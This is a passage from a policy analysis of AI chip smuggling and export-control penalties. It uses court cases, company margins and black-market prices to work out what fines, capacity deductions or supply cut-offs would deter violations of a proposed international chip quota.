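Court cases give one rough measure of the scale of smuggling. If an eight-processor server costs about $300,000, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy around 8,300 servers containing 67,000 processors. The real number depends on the models and prices. It may also be lower because the $2.5 billion is what the defendants allegedly planned to divert, and not all of it may have reached China. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that only 74 of 130 servers reached China.

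Court cases also miss undiscovered schemes. A 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security tried to include them by using indirect evidence, and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the 67,000 processors in the Super Micro case were spread evenly over two years, one year of that alleged scheme would equal almost a quarter of the median estimate and more than three times the lowest. The lowest estimate therefore looks doubtful if most of those servers did reach China.

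That range is so wide that it is very hard to measure the effect of any penalty. Even if a fine had halved the trade, the drop would be well within the uncertainty.

### Why neither smuggling nor silence settles the question

Continued smuggling shows that penalties haven't deterred everyone, but we can't conclude that they have failed without knowing how much smuggling there would have been otherwise. These cases are also poor evidence of whether corporate fines work, because the people charged are mostly brokers, contractors and owners of small companies. They have more to fear from prison than from a fine based on transaction value, and some had no large legitimate business to lose.

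Effective enforcement can make smuggling more tempting for the remaining sellers. If most suppliers refuse to sell to China, chips become scarcer there and their price rises. This raises the profit margin m and the break-even detection probability. A fine that stopped cautious companies might therefore leave the trade to people willing to take the risk.

A lack of new cases would be just as hard to interpret. Six investigations could result from 12 schemes of which the authorities caught half, or from 60 of which they caught a tenth. If the number of schemes halved while the detection rate doubled, the number of cases would stay the same. Officials also don't make all the discoveries themselves. A private firm found TSMC's die in Huawei's processor.

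The same caution applies to individual companies. There has been no public finding that ZTE broke export law again after its 2018 settlement. This may be because the ban deterred it, because BIS has had a monitor inside the company, or because any violations have stayed hidden.

### Signs that companies became more careful

The best evidence that a fine changed another company's behaviour is that a potential supplier cited Seagate's fine when it declined to supply Bosch with anything for Huawei. Bosch also knew about the fine, but its own sales continued. This may be partly because Bosch would have had to end an existing business, while the supplier was giving up a possible new contract.

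Applied Materials also behaved differently when more was at stake. Its engineers left Jinhua on the day of the ban in 2018, but two years later it began planning the Korean route that kept its sales to SMIC going. It had a much stronger reason to look for a favourable reading of the rules than it had with Jinhua, though it believed the route was legal, so it wasn't knowingly choosing to pay a fine.

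Independent directors will supervise Nvidia's export controls, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026), and the company is hiring a compliance chief who will report to a board committee. EconoTimes says the new officer will also report to Huang. These changes followed a scandal and several investigations, so they are poor evidence of whether fines change conduct. But they fit the research on corporate deterrence, which found clearer effects from inspections than from punishment alone.

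After prosecutors charged three people with trying to route servers through Thailand, Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its screening and received no processors from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is encouraging about those buyers, but in the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly obtained Nvidia processors inside another company's servers.

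Buyers can also turn to deals that the rules cover less clearly. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These deals aren't necessarily illegal. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but it exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. How much of this trade it stops may therefore depend on whether officials apply the exemption to Chinese-owned companies with American headquarters.

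## What the record implies for penalties on breaking a chip quota

A penalty for breaking a chip quota has to make an extra accelerator unprofitable on average. For each penalty multiple that BIS has imposed in the export-control cases, the deterrence condition gives the chance of detection needed to do this. That chance depends heavily on the profit margin, which is far higher for AI accelerators than for the disk drives and sensors in those cases.

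### A worked example in round numbers

Suppose an accelerator has a legal price of 1 and costs 0.4 to produce. A firm that makes one above its quota and sells it at that price gains 0.6, if it had no lawful use for that capacity. A fine of k times the price deters the sale when the chance of paying it exceeds 0.6/k.

The table uses four multiples: Seagate's (0.27), Bosch's (0.5), the current American ceiling (2), and the ceiling proposed in Congress (4). It also covers a case where scarcity triples the price of an illegal chip, which raises the gain to 2.6. "None" means the sale is profitable even if a fine is certain.

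| Penalty multiple | Sold at the legal price | Sold at triple the price, fine based on the legal price | Sold at triple the price, fine based on the price paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | None | None | None |
| 0.5 | None | None | None |
| 2 | 30% | None | 43% |
| 4 | 15% | 65% | 22% |

If the fine were the same multiple of sales as Seagate's, a firm that inspectors caught every time would still keep a profit of 33% of the legal price on each extra accelerator. If accelerators sold for triple the legal price, a firm fined twice the legal price would keep 60% of that price, as much as it makes on a lawful sale.

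Confiscating the gain on top of the fine, which did not happen in Bosch's case, would lower the break-even probability at the legal price to 55% for Bosch's multiple and 23% for a multiple of 2.

Delay has the opposite effect. If the firm pays the penalty three years after the sale and can earn 10% a year in the meantime, the 30% in the table rises to 40%.

### The same calculation with figures from 2026

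The assumed margin of 60% is about right for a foundry but too low for a chip designer. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) gives TSMC's gross margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 66.4% and its operating margin as 58.7%. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending 25 October.

Nvidia's profit margin on a single chip can exceed its company-wide average. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the B200 accelerator's production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the margin is 82%.

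Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts Broadcom's gross margin on them at 50% to 65%.

| Margin used | Margin | Break-even probability at a multiple of 2 | At a multiple of 4 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-number example | 60% | 30% | 15% | Assumed |
| TSMC, operating | 59% | 29% | 15% | Company accounts |
| TSMC, gross | 66% | 33% | 17% | Company accounts |
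| Broadcom on TPUs | 50–65% | 25–33% | 13–16% | Outside estimate |
| Nvidia, gross | 75% | 37% | 19% | Company accounts |
| Nvidia's B200 at $35,000 | 82% | 41% | 20% | Outside estimate |

Moving from the assumed margin to the highest one raises the required chance of a fine by about a third, a much smaller effect than the choice of multiple. Bosch's multiple of 0.5 would at most cancel the gain, and only at the lowest margin in the table with certain detection. The same multiple was a reasonable threat to Bosch because its sensors and software had a margin of only about 16%. A penalty multiple set for one product therefore can't be applied to another without accounting for the difference in margins.

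The figures from the accounts are measured, but they cover everything the two companies sell. This is only a small problem for Nvidia, because 93% of its revenue that quarter came from data centre products. However, Epoch AI notes that complete servers probably earn lower margins than the chips inside them. The B200 figure is estimated from ranges for inputs that the companies don't publish, such as the share of dies that are usable, which is put at 40% to 70%.

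TSMC's margin also varies by quarter. It fell in the third quarter because the company shipped more of its newest 2-nanometre chips, according to *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). A change of one or two percentage points barely affects the table.

Nobody has measured the chance of detection. These percentages are the detection rates an inspectorate would have to achieve, and no chip quota exists from which to learn whether it could.

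### Who gains from an extra chip

The profit margin on chips made over a quota overstates what a firm gains by breaking it if the firm could have used the factory for other chips. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand still far exceeded supply, Yicai reported. A foundry that had reached its AI limit could therefore probably fill its lines with chips for phones or ordinary servers.

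Suppose a foundry sells an AI wafer for $17,000, Epoch AI's estimate for the process used to make the B200, and earns TSMC's average gross margin on it, or about $11,300. If the most profitable lawful wafer would have earned $10,000 (an invented figure), the foundry gains only $1,300 per wafer by breaking the quota. A fine of twice the wafer's price would then deter it if the chance of being fined were above 4%.

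Nvidia has no comparable alternative, because it sells little besides AI hardware. Advanced packaging lines don't either, since the largest AI chip designers take about 90% of that capacity. A foundry on its own might therefore be fairly easy to deter, but the designer has far more to gain from breaking the quota and could offer the foundry a share of that gain.

### What scarcity does to the price

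The tripled price in the example is close to what smuggled servers cost in mid-2026. In June, a Blackwell B300 server with eight Nvidia processors sold for about $1.1 million on the Chinese black market and roughly $400,000 in the United States, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million in early November. By the end of that month, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

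If a chip sells illegally for six times its legal price, a seller with Nvidia's average margin gains about 5.75 times the legal price. A fine of four times the legal price couldn't deter that sale, even if detection were certain. A fine of twice the price actually paid would deter it if the chance of detection were at least 48%. That required chance can never exceed 50%, because a seller can't gain more than the buyer pays. More generally, a fine of k times the price paid never requires a chance of detection higher than 1/k. This is a good reason to tie the fine to the actual price, as long as officials can find out what it was.

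But these prices are a poor forecast of what would happen under a quota. They are mostly asking prices, and the markup goes to brokers who risk prison, not to Nvidia or TSMC.

An export ban also splits the market, so that forbidden buyers compete for a few smuggled chips while permitted buyers have plenty. This happened again in November 2026, after BIS restricted remote access to AI chips by Chinese companies. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers began offering thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers. According to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), rents for B300s in China rose by almost 10% from mid-November, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

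A quota would reduce supply and so raise the price for all buyers. A firm could mix its extra chips with lawful ones and sell them at the same high price, without any smugglers. The gain in the tripled case could still arise, but the legal price would have tripled too. The authority would mainly have to avoid basing fines on prices from before the quota.

### The foundry's invoice as a base

For a foundry, the transaction value is what its customer paid for the dies and any packaging, which is a small part of what an accelerator is worth.

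Epoch AI's cost breakdown of the B200 lists about $900 for the two processor dies, $1,100 for packaging and $2,900 for memory. Most of the remaining cost comes from parts spoiled during packaging. TSMC makes the dies and does the packaging, so its invoice comes to roughly $2,000 for a product that sells for about $35,000. The maximum fine would be $4,000, or 11% of the selling price. TSMC's share was even smaller in the Sophgo case, where the die made up about 1% of the price of Huawei's card.

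A $4,000 fine would be a serious threat to a foundry acting alone, because the foundry makes only about $1,300 on that invoice at TSMC's average gross margin. The fine would be far too small to deter a designer and a foundry that broke the quota together. The designer makes about $28,600 on each B200, so their joint gain is about $29,900 per chip. To cancel that gain, the fine would have to be 15 times the foundry's invoice if detection were certain, and 30 times if the chance of detection were 50%.

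The authority could also fine the designer, based on the price of the finished accelerator. If each fine were twice the value of the corresponding sale, the two would total $74,000, and the break-even probability would be 40%. The authority could not impose the larger fine, the one on the designer, if the quota bound only manufacturers.

The foundry's share of the cost has also shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that dies and packaging fell from 33% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 28% at the end of 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

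### Chips that a firm keeps

Some of the largest users of AI accelerators design their own and don't sell them on the open market. The price Broadcom charges Google isn't public, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates it from production costs and Broadcom's estimated margin. At a 50% margin, the price is twice the production cost, and at 65% it is 2.9 times. A fine based on that price would depend on terms the two companies set between themselves.

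Amazon does more of its chip development in-house, through its Annapurna Labs unit, which designs the Trainium accelerators with help from outside firms. A company that also owned the factory would have no invoice for its chips. None of the big AI developers owns such a factory yet. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called TeraFab, but Wei said that if TSMC takes part, it must run the plant.

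One way to value a chip that nobody sells is by the rent it could earn. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 that is busy 70% of the time (an assumed figure) brings in about $44,000 a year before electricity and other running costs. Its share of the price of a $400,000 server is $50,000. A firm that keeps an extra accelerator may therefore gain more by using it for several years than by selling it, although rents usually fall as better chips arrive.

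When the paperwork doesn't give a transaction value, BIS's guidelines already let American officials use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the seller instead.

### Market value, computing capacity, turnover or harm

Market value means what comparable accelerators sell for at the time of the violation. It is closer to the violator's gain than the foundry's invoice is, and it covers chips that a firm keeps instead of selling. Its weakness is that a company with a custom chip can argue for years about which products are comparable.

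Basing fines on computing capacity would avoid some of that argument. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s (an older accelerator used as a yardstick). A fine per chip would have missed part of the growth in computing power. If comparable chips sold for a hypothetical $14,000 per H100-equivalent, that quarter's TPUs would have a market value of $28 billion. However, designers can build chips that perform well in practice but score badly on the official measure.

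An authority could also collect the penalty in capacity, by cutting the violator's later quota. Suppose a firm loses r accelerators from next year's quota for each one it made in excess this year. If it earns the same profit on a chip in both years and can invest at a yearly return of i, the threat deters when:

p × r / (1 + i) > 1

With a return of 10%, a two-for-one deduction needs a 55% chance of detection to deter violations, and a four-for-one deduction needs 28%. These thresholds don't depend on the price or the margin, so nobody has to estimate either. But the deduction fails to deter a company or country that believes an early lead in AI is decisive, because it would willingly give up two chips next year for one now.

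A fine set as a share of turnover is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. European competition law, for example, caps fines at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. TSMC's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $187 billion a year, so the same cap would allow a fine of about $18.7 billion, 62 times Seagate's. Nvidia's maximum fine would be about $46 billion.

A maximum fine based on turnover does not rise with the size of the violation. Nvidia's maximum would equal the profit on about 1.6 million B200s, and every chip beyond that would add nothing to the fine. If officials imposed the maximum for a small overrun, a firm already slightly over its limit would have no reason to stop there.

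In theory, harm is the best base for a penalty, because mistakes in measuring harm usually matter less than mistakes in measuring gain. For a chip quota, however, harm is nearly unusable as a dollar figure. A thousand extra accelerators would hardly help a country leave the agreement and race ahead, while a million might end the agreement, and nobody can put a dollar value on either outcome with much confidence.

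An authority could still make the fine grow the way the harm does by raising the multiple as the overrun grows. For example, with a quota of one million accelerators worth $35,000 each, the fine could be twice the market value for the first 1% above the quota, four times for the next 4%, and eight times for anything more. A firm that made 100,000 too many would owe $20.3 billion, or 5.8 times the value of the extra chips. Nvidia earned the amount of that fine in about four weeks in its latest quarter.

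Market value looks like the best starting point for the penalty, with computing capacity used to estimate a value for chips that have no price. That value would then be multiplied by a number that rises with the overrun. All the multiples in this schedule are invented, and the highest would go well beyond anything American export law allows or Congress has proposed.

### Where the comparison with export controls breaks down

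In every export-control case so far, one government wrote the rule, investigated the company and collected the fine. Under a quota agreement, each government would probably punish its own firms for making chips that might help it. Even parts of the same government can disagree about enforcement. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* describes how Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive fueled scrutiny by Congress. Under an agreement, a foreign rival would have to apply that kind of pressure, and a government could more easily dismiss it as self-interested.

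This difference weakens fines the most, because a fine that a state-owned foundry pays to its own government never leaves the state. One remedy would be for each country's chipmakers to deposit money in a third country that the agreement's administrators could draw on. ZTE's escrow account at an American bank worked on this principle, but ZTE accepted it while cut off from its suppliers, whereas governments would have to accept the arrangement in advance and on equal terms.

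A quota is easier to enforce than an export control in one respect, because it restricts how much a foundry makes rather than who receives it. TSMC can plausibly argue that it didn't know where Sophgo's dies were going, but a foundry could hardly claim not to know how many wafers it had processed. This makes strict liability easier to defend and violations easier to detect, so the export-control record may be too pessimistic a guide on both points.

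What counts as an AI chip would still be somewhat unclear, especially if designers split their products into smaller dies. A designer could also spread its orders across several foundries, each staying within its own limit. Inspectors would have to add up the orders, because no single foundry would see the total.

The third difference is how much a firm needs American supplies. TSMC depends on American equipment, so the United States could hurt it badly. But the damage would spread much further than it did when the 89-day ban on ZTE interrupted about $560 million of purchases from American suppliers. If TSMC stopped for 89 days, its customers would go without about $45 billion of chips at the current rate of sales, and most of the dies would not be for AI accelerators.

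Chinese foundries, by contrast, have worked under American restrictions for years, and their customers are adjusting too. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. The United States can't punish Chinese foundries by withholding supplies it has already cut off, so Beijing would probably have to enforce any quota on them.

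The last difference is that a government may reimburse the violator. If it covers a share s of the fine, the break-even probability rises from m/k to m/(k(1 − s)). In the round-number example with a fine of twice the price, a 50% reimbursement raises that probability from 30% to 60%, and with a reimbursement of 70% or more the fine can't deter at all.

Support in the form of a cheap loan, a tax break or a large government order would work as well as cash and be much harder for the other side to detect. China's backing of Fujian Jinhua and its possible help for ZTE suggest that such support is a realistic worry. The American government could just as well reward a chipmaker whose extra production it secretly wanted.

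If a violator has that kind of support, the penalty has to fall on the state. Cutting the country's whole quota would do that, because a government can't give back to its chipmakers an allowance it has lost. The other parties would still have to agree to the cut, and under the MIRI draft's unanimity rule, the United States and China could each block it.

### Fines

The case for fines is that they can increase with each chip over the quota and do little harm to anyone but the violator. They could also be much larger than in the past. A fine of twice the market value of 100,000 B200s would be $7 billion, more than 23 times Seagate's. Nvidia would earn that back in ten days. The company would also be free to keep trading, as Applied Materials was after paying the legal maximum.

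Legal limits on fines and officials' habits are real obstacles. Of the three large BIS fines on Seagate, Bosch and Applied Materials, only the one on Applied Materials would have come close to deterring anyone who sold accelerators. Countries could change these limits and habits when they wrote the rules for a quota. The harder objection is that governments may not want to collect the fines. A government that has decided to break the agreement can fine its chipmaker in public and repay it in private, so fines are a weak tool against a company that cheats with its government's approval, though they work against one that is cheating its own government.

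### Loss of access

Unlike a fine, cutting off supplies can stop the violation as well as punish it. A factory that can't get parts or materials makes fewer chips, even if its owner doesn't care about money or someone else pays its bills. The authority also doesn't have to estimate a price or a margin. ZTE's main business stopped within four weeks of the cutoff, and the company paid $1 billion to restart it.

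TSMC could reasonably doubt this threat, because losing $45 billion of chips would badly hurt the United States and its allies.

A narrower cut-off could avoid much of this problem. If the authority withheld high-bandwidth memory for the violator's accelerators, or supplies for its packaging lines, phone chip production could continue almost as before, because AI accelerators use most of both the memory and the packaging. Only three firms make that memory, none of them Chinese, so for now the threat would be strong against a firm with no other source. The threat would weaken as soon as a Chinese company learned to make enough of the memory, and it would encourage Beijing to fund the attempt.

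### Suspended penalties and deposits

A government can combine an immediate fine with a suspended ban on supplying the firm, as BIS did with ZTE. The firm keeps operating, its customers keep getting chips, and the government can still threaten the ban, which costs the government nothing unless it takes effect.

A new unlawful sale would not activate Seagate's suspended order, and a penalty for breaking a chip quota should not have a similar gap. The order in ZTE's second settlement is a better model because its triggers are broader. For a chipmaker, the equivalent triggers would be exceeding the quota again, falsifying a production log or refusing to admit inspectors.

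A deposit would make the fine easier to collect. If a firm had a quota of one million accelerators at $35,000 each, a fine of twice the value of a 5% overrun would be $3.5 billion. Depositing that much in advance would cost the firm $350 million a year if it could otherwise earn a 10% return on the money. That is 1% of the price of each accelerator, which an honest chipmaker would object to but could afford.

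The most serious problem with a suspended penalty is that it takes effect only after a second offence. That was tolerable in ZTE's case because each shipment did limited harm. Under a quota, however, a single large overrun could give a country enough capacity to abandon the agreement, and the chips would already be running by the time the suspended cut-off took effect.

The government could partly solve this by suspending the cut-off only for small overruns. For large ones, it would apply the cut-off at once and order the firm to surrender the extra chips. The threshold would have to be low enough that a firm couldn't do serious damage just below it. An immediate cut-off would also bring back the credibility problem for the largest violations, where the government most needs the firm to believe the threat. Frequent inspections would help more than a harsher penalty in those cases, because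 they could catch an overrun while it was still small enough for an ordinary fine.
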